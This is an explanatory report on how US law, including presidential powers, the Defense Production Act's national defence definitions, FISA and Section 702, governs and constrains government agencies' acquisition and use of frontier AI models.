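# Government use of frontier AI under vague national security law and broad executive powers

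## What should a reader know first about executive power and government AI?

Government use of frontier AI means public agencies buying, operating and restricting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. In the United States, the most visible user is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Much of the law on such use depends on the term "national security", meaning the protection of a state against grave threats. Many US statutes use the term without defining it, or define it differently from one another. The executive branch (the president and the departments and agencies under him) is the first, and often the only, branch to apply those statutes.

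Suppose an intelligence office inside the Pentagon runs a frontier model on a classified network. The office bought the model to summarise foreign news. Its director now wants to use it to search purchased phone location data, including some Americans', for people in touch with a hostile government. The statute lets the office analyse data for "national security" purposes but does not define the phrase. The director decides that the search qualifies, a lawyer in the same department agrees, and the search goes ahead.

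The example is invented, and it is simplified because a real director would also have to satisfy the Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the office's own rules. But the problem it shows is real. The person who wants to use the model in a new way also decides whether the law permits it, and because the model is general-purpose, the new use requires no new purchase that might prompt a review. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, since someone in the executive has to interpret the statute first, and threats can arise before Congress defines its terms.

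### Where presidential power comes from

Any order a US president gives must be authorized by the Constitution or a statute. Article II of the Constitution gives the president the executive power, command of the armed forces and a duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. These clauses are short, and presidents have interpreted them broadly. In foreign policy, the executive has at times claimed authority under Article II to act entirely on its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President’s Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025).

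Most of the president's other powers come from statutes, some of which he can use only after declaring a national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, he must name the statutes he means to use. Congress can end the emergency by a joint resolution, which he can veto. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, identified two emergency statutes that might apply to AI. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act authorises broad economic sanctions, and presidents already use it. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 authorises the seizure or shutdown of electronic devices, possibly including computers and servers, though Bullock and colleagues thought its use unlikely.

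The usual test of whether a president has exceeded his powers dates from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a Supreme Court case that arose from a labour dispute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers called a nationwide strike. According to the Court, President Truman believed a stoppage would immediately jeopardise national defence, because nearly all weapons contained steel. He ordered the seizure of the mills a few hours before the strike was due to begin. Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress* notes that he cited no specific statute and relied on his general powers under the Constitution and laws. The Court ruled against him six to three.

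Justice Robert Jackson began his separate *Youngstown* opinion by remarking that "comprehensive and undefined presidential powers hold both practical advantages and grave dangers". He then sorted presidential acts into three categories. He called this grouping "somewhat over-simplified" (quoted in Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)*), but it has had more lasting influence than the rest of the case.

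In the first category, the president acts with the express or implied authority of Congress. His power is then at its greatest because it combines his own powers with everything Congress can delegate. In October 2023, for example, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing certain large models. The reports had to cover the companies' training runs, their protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Bullock and colleagues traced the order to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industry and national defence. That section lets the president collect information. Critics objected that the Act concerned production and gave no power to restrict. Bullock and colleagues found the objection dubious, and by July 2024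 nobody had sued.

The second category covers matters on which Congress has neither granted nor denied authority. Jackson called it a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary AI testing under the National Security Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a president required such testing before any model could be sold, and no statute covered the requirement, he would be acting in this zone. His lawyers would first look for a statute that authorized it, probably the Defense Production Act. Bullock and colleagues thought a full licensing regime for frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

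In the third category, the president acts against the will of Congress and can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress holds over the same matter. Jackson put the steel seizure here because Congress had already laid down other ways of dealing with such disputes. In AI, a conflict of this kind could arise over section 1535 of a recent defence authorisation act, which requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in a commentary. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. A president who ordered it to disband would have to argue that the Constitution gives him control over the subject that Congress cannot limit.

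Jackson wrote only for himself, but the Supreme Court later adopted his approach. According to the Congressional Research Service, how closely the Court examines a president's act now depends on whether Congress authorised the act, was silent or prohibited it. Much therefore depends on how the statute is read. An official who reads "national security" widely can claim that Congress authorised almost any use of a model, even where a stricter reader would say that Congress was silent or prohibited it. A court can reject that claim, but only if someone brings a case.

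### Who can change a limit

The legal instruments that limit government AI vary widely in strength. The table ranks them roughly from hardest to easiest to change.

| Instrument | Who can change it | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Normally two-thirds of each house of Congress plus three-quarters of the states | The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches |
| Statute | Congress with the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house over his veto | The duty to report on advanced AI by January 2027 |
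| Regulation | The agency responsible, often after public notice and comment | Export licensing rules for software |
| Executive order | The president alone | The 2023 order on model reporting |
| Department directive | The secretary or an authorised deputy | Pentagon rules on autonomy in weapons |
| Justice Department legal opinion | The office that wrote it, the attorney general or the president | Advice on whether an agency may lawfully run a given search |
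| Contract | Both parties together, though the government can usually end it alone | A developer's ban on domestic surveillance |

The Justice Department opinion does not fit the ranking well. The department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the rest of the executive branch on what the law allows, and agencies treat its advice as binding. The office cannot amend a statute, but an agency with a permissive opinion will act much as if Congress had done so. The opinion may never become public.

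A contractual limit on government AI use is firmer than a directive while the contract lasts, because neither party can rewrite it alone. But a customer who dislikes one supplier's terms can go to another. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in July 2026 that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast. That is the company's own description of its terms. Because contracts have this weakness, OpenAI has good reason to support legislation on the highest-risk military uses, as it does. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began over similar limits.

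A president can revoke an executive order immediately, without a vote in Congress. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

Officials lower in the executive branch may not follow even its own AI guidelines. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets of responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed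 the review, said the memo was "not a department instruction". The division that teaches the tenets was allowed to hire ten people but had filled three of the posts by February.

Ten projects are too few to give a rate for all 300. Some were at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards the tenets. Still, a team that ignored the memo broke no law. A formal directive would bind the staff more tightly, but the secretary could rewrite it or grant exceptions, and outsiders can seldom go to court to enforce it. A senior official can change a lot within a department by signing an order. In a letter of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered oversight of Maven, the military's main targeting platform, moved from one agency to the Pentagon's AI office within 30 days, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026),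 a Reuters story. The story does not mention the letter loosening any limits. To move the deadline in section 1535, however, Feinberg or the secretary would have had to ask Congress.

Statutes have their own defects, since Congress often includes waivers, courts rarely enforce reporting duties, and amendments are slow while the technology changes quickly. The administration argues for keeping limits inside the department because it wants to move fast. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported. He may be right about those risks, but his argument supports quick decisions more strongly than it supports letting the department set the limits on its own use of AI.

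### Why the limits are unclear

Some limits are unclear because their wording is vague. Bullock and colleagues show that Congress has repeatedly expanded the definition of "national defense" in the Defense Production Act to include energy production, homeland security, space and the restoration of critical infrastructure. The government has used the Act to order face masks in a pandemic and to send natural gas to California. Congress expanded that definition publicly, but when a statute doesn't define a term at all, the official who applies it can broaden its meaning without a vote. A tighter definition would help make the limits clear.

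Clearer wording would not limit a broad delegation, in which the words are already plain but the discretion is wide. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as he deems necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. A particular demand can therefore be unwise without being unlawful. To narrow such a power, Congress would have to attach conditions, such as an expiry date, a required finding of fact or another body's consent.

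Secret interpretation is a separate problem, because anyone can read the statute but not the meaning the government has given it. After 2001, US law let investigators obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government persuaded a surveillance court, sitting in secret, that the word covered Americans' phone records in bulk, and the public found out only through a leak in 2013. Biden's AI order, which named no specific provision of the Defense Production Act, raised a milder version of the problem. Commerce officials announced on social media in January 2024 that reporting had begun, but by July, Bullock and colleagues noted, the department had published no further details. Redrafting the statute won't fix this unless the government must also publish its interpretation.

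### How frontier models reach agencies

How an agency obtains a model affects which limits come with it. The simplest way is a direct contract with the developer. The Pentagon awarded as much as $800 million to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic for custom systems, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Civilian agencies also buy AI. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the General Services Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

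An agency can also rent a model through a cloud provider. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, listed Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle among the companies with services at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for classified work. The Pentagon is still working out these arrangements. Under Secretary Emil Michael ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud services can operate on classified networks in a memo of 27 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The study will cover security approvals, purchasing rules and how vendors would access customer data. An agency that buys through a cloud company may have no contract with the model's developer. In that case, the developer's usage policy (its own rules on permitted uses) binds the agency only to the extent that the cloud contract includes the same terms.

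Some developers make government-only versions of their AI models. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes two of them, ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok for Government. Outside researchers can test the public ChatGPT, but their results may not apply to a version they cannot use.

Most Pentagon staff access these models through GenAI.mil, a portal the department opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that Grok and ChatGPT joined it on 31 August 2026. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, estimated that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the current administration. In September he said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used it almost daily, according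 to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Mazol also promised frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks.

Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another official within days. Mazol's number was probably out of date, because Edwards had reported the same 1.7 million in early July. All these counts come from officials who have an interest in promoting the programme, and none separates people drafting memos from people analysing intelligence.

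The last route is through an integrator, a company that builds other firms' models into a larger product. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports to propose targets, which Palantir says humans select and approve. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, during the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited the system with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Claude was one of the models in Maven, according to Newsmax, so the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic extended to a targeting system it had bought from Palantir.

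## How does US law define national security, and who applies the definition?

The rules on an agency's use of a frontier model depend partly on how Congress defined a few security terms. Congress defined these terms separately for different fields and assigned different officials to apply them.

The five definitions that matter most for AI come from the Defense Production Act; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs wiretaps and similar spying inside the United States; federal information security law; the Classified Information Procedures Act, which governs classified evidence in criminal trials; and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions statute.

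| Statute | Term | Key wording | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | National defense | "programs for military and energy production or construction", plus "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity" | Orders to industry, subsidies, demands for information |
| FISA (1978) | Foreign intelligence information | Information that "relates to" protection against listed foreign threats, or to "the national defense or the security of the United States" | Whether the government may seek a surveillance order |
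| Information security law | National security system | A system that "involves intelligence activities" or is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions", among other functions | Which security rules bind the agency |
| Classified Information Procedures Act (1980) | National security | "the national defense and foreign relations of the United States" | How a criminal court handles secret evidence |
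| IEEPA (1977) | Unusual and extraordinary threat | A threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States" | Sanctions and bans on transactions |

### What each definition covers

Congress has repeatedly widened the Defense Production Act's definition. In 1950 it covered military and atomic energy operations, according to Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. Mehra dates the addition of energy production to 1980, after the oil crisis of the 1970s. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *§ 4552. Definitions*, Congress also added stockpiling and military aid to foreign nations in 1953, space in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

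The 2009 amendments, which Mehra calls relatively minor, may matter more for AI than the others because Congress rewrote the definition of "critical technology" that year. The term now includes any technology the president designates as "essential to the national defense". Before then, it covered technologies identified in certain official plans, and the president could add only "emerging or dual use" technologies.

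The definition also depends on a term that Congress did not define, national security. Critical infrastructure means systems, "physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have "a debilitating impact on national security". The Act specifies only that national security includes economic security and public health.

FISA's definition of foreign intelligence information, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), covers threats such as attack, sabotage, terrorism, foreign spying and, since 2024, the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths. It also covers information about a foreign power or territory that relates to defence, security or foreign affairs, which includes most of what a foreign ministry does. Information about a "United States person" (a citizen, permanent resident or company incorporated in the United States) must be "necessary" for countering those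 threats or for defence, security or foreign affairs, while other information need only relate to them.

Two related definitions lack that stricter test. The U.S. Code's *§ 3365. Foreign intelligence information*, which governs the sharing of information found in criminal investigations, covers information "whether or not concerning a United States person" if it relates to protection against much the same threats. The U.S. Code's *§3003. Definitions* (2023) defines "foreign intelligence" as information on the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations or persons, even if they pose no threat. A report on a foreign student's harmless software project would meet section 3003's definition but not FISA's.

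Under the definition that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reproduces, a "national security system" is a computer system used for intelligence, cryptology, military command, weapons or anything else critical to military or intelligence missions, except routine administration such as payroll. A system that handles classified information at all times also qualifies. The definition covers systems run by an agency or by a contractor on its behalf. But an older procurement statute, in the U.S. Code's *Section 11103 · Applicability to national security systems*, uses the same term only for systems "operated by the Federal Government". A model on a contractor's servers may therefore be a national security system under one definition but not the other. One of the two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds also depends on this term.

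The Classified Information Procedures Act is the only one of the five that defines "national security" itself, using two other broad terms, national defence and foreign relations. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification uses nearly the same words, with "or" in place of "and".

IEEPA does not define "unusual and extraordinary threat", and presidents have declared dozens of them even though the statute requires each to be "unusual". The statute's firmest limit is that the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. In January 2025 President Trump described inadequate domestic energy capacity as an "unusual and extraordinary threat", as Frudd reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act To Increase Petroleum Production* (2026). He declared that emergency under the National Emergencies Act, which does not require a foreign source. To use IEEPA's sanctions powers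 against the same problem, he would have had to identify a substantial foreign source.

### Who makes the finding

| Term | Who decides | What the official must show | What Congress learns | Whether a court can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National defense | The president, or officials to whom he delegates | Usually a finding of his own; the content varies by power | A yearly report, plus notice of some large commitments | Possible, mainly when a company resists an order |
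| Foreign intelligence information | A senior security official, with the attorney general's approval | A certification, plus probable cause about the target | Regular reports to the intelligence and judiciary committees | Yes, in a secret court, normally before surveillance of a named target begins |
| National security system | The agency that runs the system | That the system does one of the listed jobs | Summaries of security evaluations | Rarely; outsiders have no direct way to challenge the label |
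| National security (classified evidence) | The official who classifies the information | Damage that the official can identify or describe | Reports on prosecutions dropped to protect secrets | The trial judge controls use of the evidence but seldom reviews the classification |
| Unusual and extraordinary threat | The president | A declaration of emergency, with no set standard of proof | An immediate report with reasons, then one every six months | Courts seldom question the threat; they more readily ask whether a measure fits the statute |

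Under the Defense Production Act, a presidential finding can do little more than repeat the statute. The president must find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" before officials consult industry on voluntary agreements. Trump used that language to make the finding in a memorandum on munitions of 11 June 2026, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

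Trump had evidence for his finding. According to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, a research centre estimated in April that the United States might have used more than half its stock of four critical munitions against Iran. Yet two days before the memorandum came out, Defense Secretary Hegseth said on television that "our stockpiles are great". His statement is hard to reconcile with Trump's finding, though the finding concerned production capacity as well as stocks. Nothing in the Act required the administration to reconcile the two.

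Congress did require more for some powers. Before the president subsidises an industry under section 303 of the Defense Production Act, he must ordinarily find that the industry could not otherwise meet defence needs in time. He can waive the section's requirements with a single finding that a shortfall would "severely impair national defense capability". Trump did this for petroleum on 22 October 2026. Frudd reported that Trump still gave reasons in the memorandum, including financing constraints and slow permits. *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, also records the waiver.

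FISA is the only one of the five under which the government normally needs a judge's approval before it acts. The judge mainly decides whether the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. The certifying official largely decides whether the information sought counts as foreign intelligence information, because a judge can reject the certification on its substance only if the target is a US person and the certification is clearly erroneous.

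Agencies decide which of their own computer systems count as national security systems. NIST's *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (2003) provides a checklist that NIST developed with the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency. NIST's ordinary requirements don't apply to systems an agency has given this label. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3557. National security systems*, the agency's head is responsible for protecting them. The U.S. Code (2023) also requires an inspector general or outside auditor to evaluate each agency's information security every year, but the agency's head chooses who evaluates the national security systems. Some AI policy has a similar exception. Mehra notes that Trump's first-term order on trustworthy AI in government covered only uses outside national security and defence.

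In a criminal trial, the Classified Information Procedures Act applies only after someone has classified the material. The judge decides whether the defendant may use it and can approve a summary in its place. If the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charges. Keeping the material secret can therefore lose the government its case, a risk that officials do not face when they invoke the other four definitions.

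### Applying the definitions to one model

Suppose a US developer trains a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, including the control software of power stations. The model could help defenders repair the flaws or attackers exploit them.

The Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" covers programmes and activities, so the model itself does not qualify. A programme that uses the model to protect the power grid easily does, since critical infrastructure includes cyber-based systems. Even Mehra, who wants a narrow reading, accepts that the ordinary meaning of national security probably now includes protecting power grids and communication networks from cyberattack. The president could also designate the underlying technology as critical. Biden's 2023 order on AI reporting addressed a similar case, listing the automated discovery and exploitation of software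 flaws among the abilities that could bring a model within its reporting rules.

FISA's definition applies to information, so it may cover some of an AI model's output but not the model itself. A flaw the model finds in a hospital's booking software is not foreign intelligence information, but traces of a foreign spy service exploiting that flaw probably are. If the hospital company is incorporated in the United States, it is a US person, and information about its network qualifies only if it is necessary to protect against the spying. An analyst who wanted to keep everything the model had found on that network would have to justify each part under that test.

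The same model, with identical weights, can be part of a national security system or not, depending on who runs it and why. It is not part of one when the developer runs it on its servers for banks and software companies. It becomes part of one if the National Security Agency uses it to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. If the Department of Veterans Affairs uses it to check payroll software, the exclusion for routine administration probably applies.

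The Classified Information Procedures Act would not cover a model that the developer built for itself, because the executive can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. If the model compiled a list of flaws in military software for the Pentagon, that list could be classified. The Act would then apply if, for example, prosecutors charged an employee with leaking it.

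A model built in the United States does not by itself meet IEEPA's definition, because the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. Foreign hackers who obtained the model would meet it. The president might not need a new finding in that case, because President Obama declared foreign cyberattacks an unusual and extraordinary threat in 2015, and Presidents Trump and Biden later extended the emergency.

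Only the Defense Production Act and IEEPA could readily apply while the model is still in private hands, and under both the president makes the finding himself. The other three generally apply after an agency has started using the model or handling its output.

### What a shared definition does

If the executive, Congress, the courts and developers shared a definition of national security and applied it the same way, the developer in the example could predict the government's demands. The developer can already tell that its model is not classified, but the Act lists no features that a technology must have to qualify as critical, so it cannot tell whether a president will designate the technology. Before it knows, it must decide how much to spend on securing the weights, which customers to accept and what to promise them.

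A court needs a definition to compare with the facts. If a statute refers to "energy production", a judge can check whether a refinery produces energy. An "unusual and extraordinary threat" is harder to identify because the statute gives no baseline for what is usual. Most judges will accept the president's view of whether a threat qualifies, partly because they have no standard to test it against.

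Congress needs its terms to keep a stable meaning to know how much power it has handed over. When it added critical infrastructure to the Defense Production Act in 2003, it was mainly concerned with terrorist attacks on telecommunications, banks, transport and power grids, according to Mehra. In 2020 Trump applied the term to meat-processing plants, which Mehra thinks exceeded the Act because the rest of the food industry could make up the shortfall. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, which gives it regular chances to correct readings it dislikes, but its amendments to the definition have mostly widened it.

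People can read the same written definition differently. Mehra disagreed with Bullock and colleagues about whether Biden could use the Act to demand reports from AI developers. Mehra argued that the Act is for securing supplies of tangible goods, and that Biden's order pursued aims with no direct link to defence, such as labelling AI-generated content and protecting workers. But Mehra took those aims from the order's general statements of policy. The reporting rules, which covered matters such as the security of model weights, were much closer to defence. Bullock and colleagues have the stronger argument on the text, though no court ruled on the question.

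The executive and the courts use nearly the same definition of national security for classified information, but it is broad enough to cover almost any matter of defence or diplomacy.

### The argument over broad wording

In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952), the political scientist Arnold Wolfers warned that the phrase might mean different things to different people, or have no precise meaning at all. Because it could still seem to offer guidance everyone agreed on, people could apply it to whatever policy they already favoured. Wolfers distinguished objective security, the absence of threats to what a nation values, from subjective security, the absence of fear of attack. The two can differ because a nation may overestimate or underestimate the threats it faces. He also treated security as a matter of degree and noted that countries sacrifice other things to get it. An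 appeal to national security therefore does not settle how much security to seek or what to give up for it.

Wolfers was writing about foreign policy, and he did not propose abandoning the term "national security." His objection is more serious when the term appears in a statute, because an official who successfully applies it also gains legal power. Congress has seldom specified whether a threat must actually exist or whether the president's fear of one is enough.

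Modern critics make a similar complaint about the Defense Production Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have used "an ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise favoured industries. Congress is partly responsible for that expansion. It added energy production to the definition in 1980, so Trump did not have to stretch the term to cover oil.

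Defenders of broad wording answer that nobody can list threats in advance. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* No. 23 (1787) that "the circumstances that endanger the safety of nations are infinite". FISA's history partly supports him. Congress did not add the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction to the definition until 2008. It did not add drug trafficking until 2024, when synthetic opioids had already been killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Similarly, nobody drafting a list of threats in 1978 would have included an AI model that finds software flaws.

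Narrow wording can also leave gaps that an adversary can use. Massey (2025), a Marine Corps lawyer, points out in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* that US investment controls apply to transactions, but anyone can download an open-source model without a transaction. A foreign military could therefore obtain such a model without triggering those controls. A statute that covered threats in general terms would be harder to avoid in this way.

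The Supreme Court has accepted loose wording even in criminal law. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), it upheld the Espionage Act's use of "national defense", which it called "a generic concept of broad connotations". But the Court relied on another part of the offence, which required prosecutors to convince a jury that the defendant intended the information to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe it would.

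Hamilton's argument is a good reason not to confine the president to a closed list of threats, but a much weaker reason to let the official who names a new threat also judge the evidence for it or leave that evidence out. IEEPA already requires the president to tell Congress why he considers a threat unusual and extraordinary. For the model in the example, Congress could keep a general phrase but require a written finding that identified the dangerous capability, the systems at risk and the evidence for both. The president could respond just as quickly to an unforeseen threat, and a court would have specific claims to test if the developer sued.

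## What does surveillance law let the government do with a frontier model?

US surveillance law mostly regulates how the government obtains data and, for some data, how officials search it. It has few rules about which software may read the data afterwards. What an agency may do with a frontier model therefore depends largely on where the agency got the data.

National security agencies have four main ways to get data on Americans. They can get a court order under FISA against one target, collect foreigners' communications under Section 702 of FISA, intercept communications under Executive Order 12333, or buy the data.

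| Route | What agencies may gather | What they may search | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual FISA order | Communications and property of a foreign power or its agent, who may be American | What the order produced, within its privacy rules | The attorney general, then a judge, for each target |
| Section 702 | Communications of foreigners abroad, including their exchanges with Americans | Stored messages, including by an American's name, if foreign intelligence is likely to turn up | A judge approves the programme yearly; FBI supervisors or lawyers approve the FBI's searches for Americans |
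| Executive Order 12333 | Mainly communications intercepted overseas | Stored data, under each agency's own procedures | Executive officials only |
| Purchase | Whatever brokers sell, such as phone locations and browsing records | Anything bought, within agency rules | The agency itself |

### Individual FISA orders

An officer who wants to wiretap a suspected foreign agent inside the United States must first get the attorney general's approval and then apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court of eleven federal judges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the application must describe the target, the communications sought, how long the surveillance will last and how the agency will limit what it keeps about Americans. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent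 and is using the account or place the agency wants to monitor.

An American can be a target if he is working for a foreign power. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that orders of this kind had 606 targets in 2025, of whom 49 were US persons. The court sometimes refuses requests, as in January 2025, when it rejected the FBI's request to use a classified technique because the FBI had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor.

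The attorney general can authorize surveillance without a court order for up to a year, but only on channels used exclusively by foreign powers, and only when agencies are unlikely to collect Americans' communications.

An agency could have a model read everything it collects under a surveillance order, subject to the order's privacy rules. This would save time but probably wouldn't change much, because analysts could already read most of what a few hundred targets write.

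### Section 702 and incidental collection

Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, lets agencies compel US phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of intelligence they want, and the surveillance court reviews the certifications and the accompanying rules once a year. Analysts then pick phone numbers and email addresses without a judge approving each target, and record why each user is probably a foreigner abroad with relevant information. The director's office counted 349,823 targets in 2025, about 20% more than the year before.

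The certifications cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, drug trafficking. The court had rejected the drug certification that February because the rules for the NSA and CIA did not explicitly include FISA's stricter "necessary" test for information about Americans. It approved the certification after the government added the test.

Agencies may not target an American under Section 702, but when a target emails an American, they get the American's messages too, which is called incidental collection. House Intelligence Committee Democrats point out in a fact sheet supporting the programme that information about an American enters the database only if a target talks to or about that person. With 350,000 targets, that could still be a great many Americans, and ODNI's report counts the targets but not the people they write to.

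The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 also widened the range of companies that must help. They now include almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, objected in testimony to Congress that this vastly expanded the programme's potential reach. A company that hosts a chatbot would plausibly qualify, so agencies could probably obtain a foreign target's conversations with a model.

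Once the messages are in the database, officials can search them for a particular American. Every search must be reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence information. FBI staff must also justify the search in writing and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department audits each of these searches within 180 days. The FBI may no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, except in emergencies or to meet its disclosure duties in litigation. FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024 and then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

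The real number may be higher. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that on 17 March 2026 the surveillance court ruled on software filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. The court reportedly held that narrowing results to one American's messages counted as a search for that person, and it ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The government missed a legal deadline of 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, and the Justice Department has reportedly appealed.

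The administration says the FBI followed the rules in 98.9% of its searches for Americans. Critics in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reply that nobody audited or counted the searches analysts made through the filters. If so, the rate covers only the searches the FBI recorded.

The ruling may matter even more for AI than for filters. FISA defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications, which fits an analyst typing a name into a search box. But an analyst could instead ask a model to describe any suspicious relationships in a large batch of messages, and the model might single out an American the analyst had never heard of. By the court's reported reasoning, this should count as a search for that person, but the agencies may disagree, and outsiders can't check while the opinion is secret.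 *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) argues more broadly that language models erode the rules that protect Americans in this kind of surveillance.

The government's supporters say that none of these searches needs a warrant. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares them to the FBI reading a suspect's tax return, which the government already holds lawfully. The surveillance court has taken this view four times, but other judges have not. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an essay by Locke Step that favours a warrant, cites a 2019 decision in which a federal appeals court treated such a search as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. A trial judge later found the FBI's searches for information about one US resident unconstitutional, though she still let prosecutors use the evidence.

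The tax comparison is weaker than it looks because people know they are sending their returns to the government, and a return is a limited document on one subject. An American emailing a cousin abroad doesn't know that the cousin is a surveillance target.

### Did Congress renew Section 702 in 2026?

As of late November 2026, Congress has not renewed Section 702, but collection continues. The 2024 law extended it only until April 2026. After two longer extensions failed, President Trump signed a stopgap lasting until 30 April (Associated Press, *Trump signs bill extending controversial surveillance powers until April 30*, 2026). Congress then moved the deadline to 12 June.

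On 29 April the House passed a bill to extend the programme to April 2029. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, it would have had FBI lawyers, rather than supervisors, approve searches for Americans and added criminal penalties for knowing violations. The bill did not require a warrant for these searches. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. On 11 June a short extension failed in the House by 198 votes to 218, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Democrats had refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence.

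Section 702 expired the next day, but a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they run out. The surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March, so agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Companies must still comply, and the 2024 rules on searches still apply. Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he wanted a quick renewal because he feared that internet companies would stop cooperating.

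The administration asked Congress in November to restore Section 702 of FISA, and some senators hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not decided whether to include it as of 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December.

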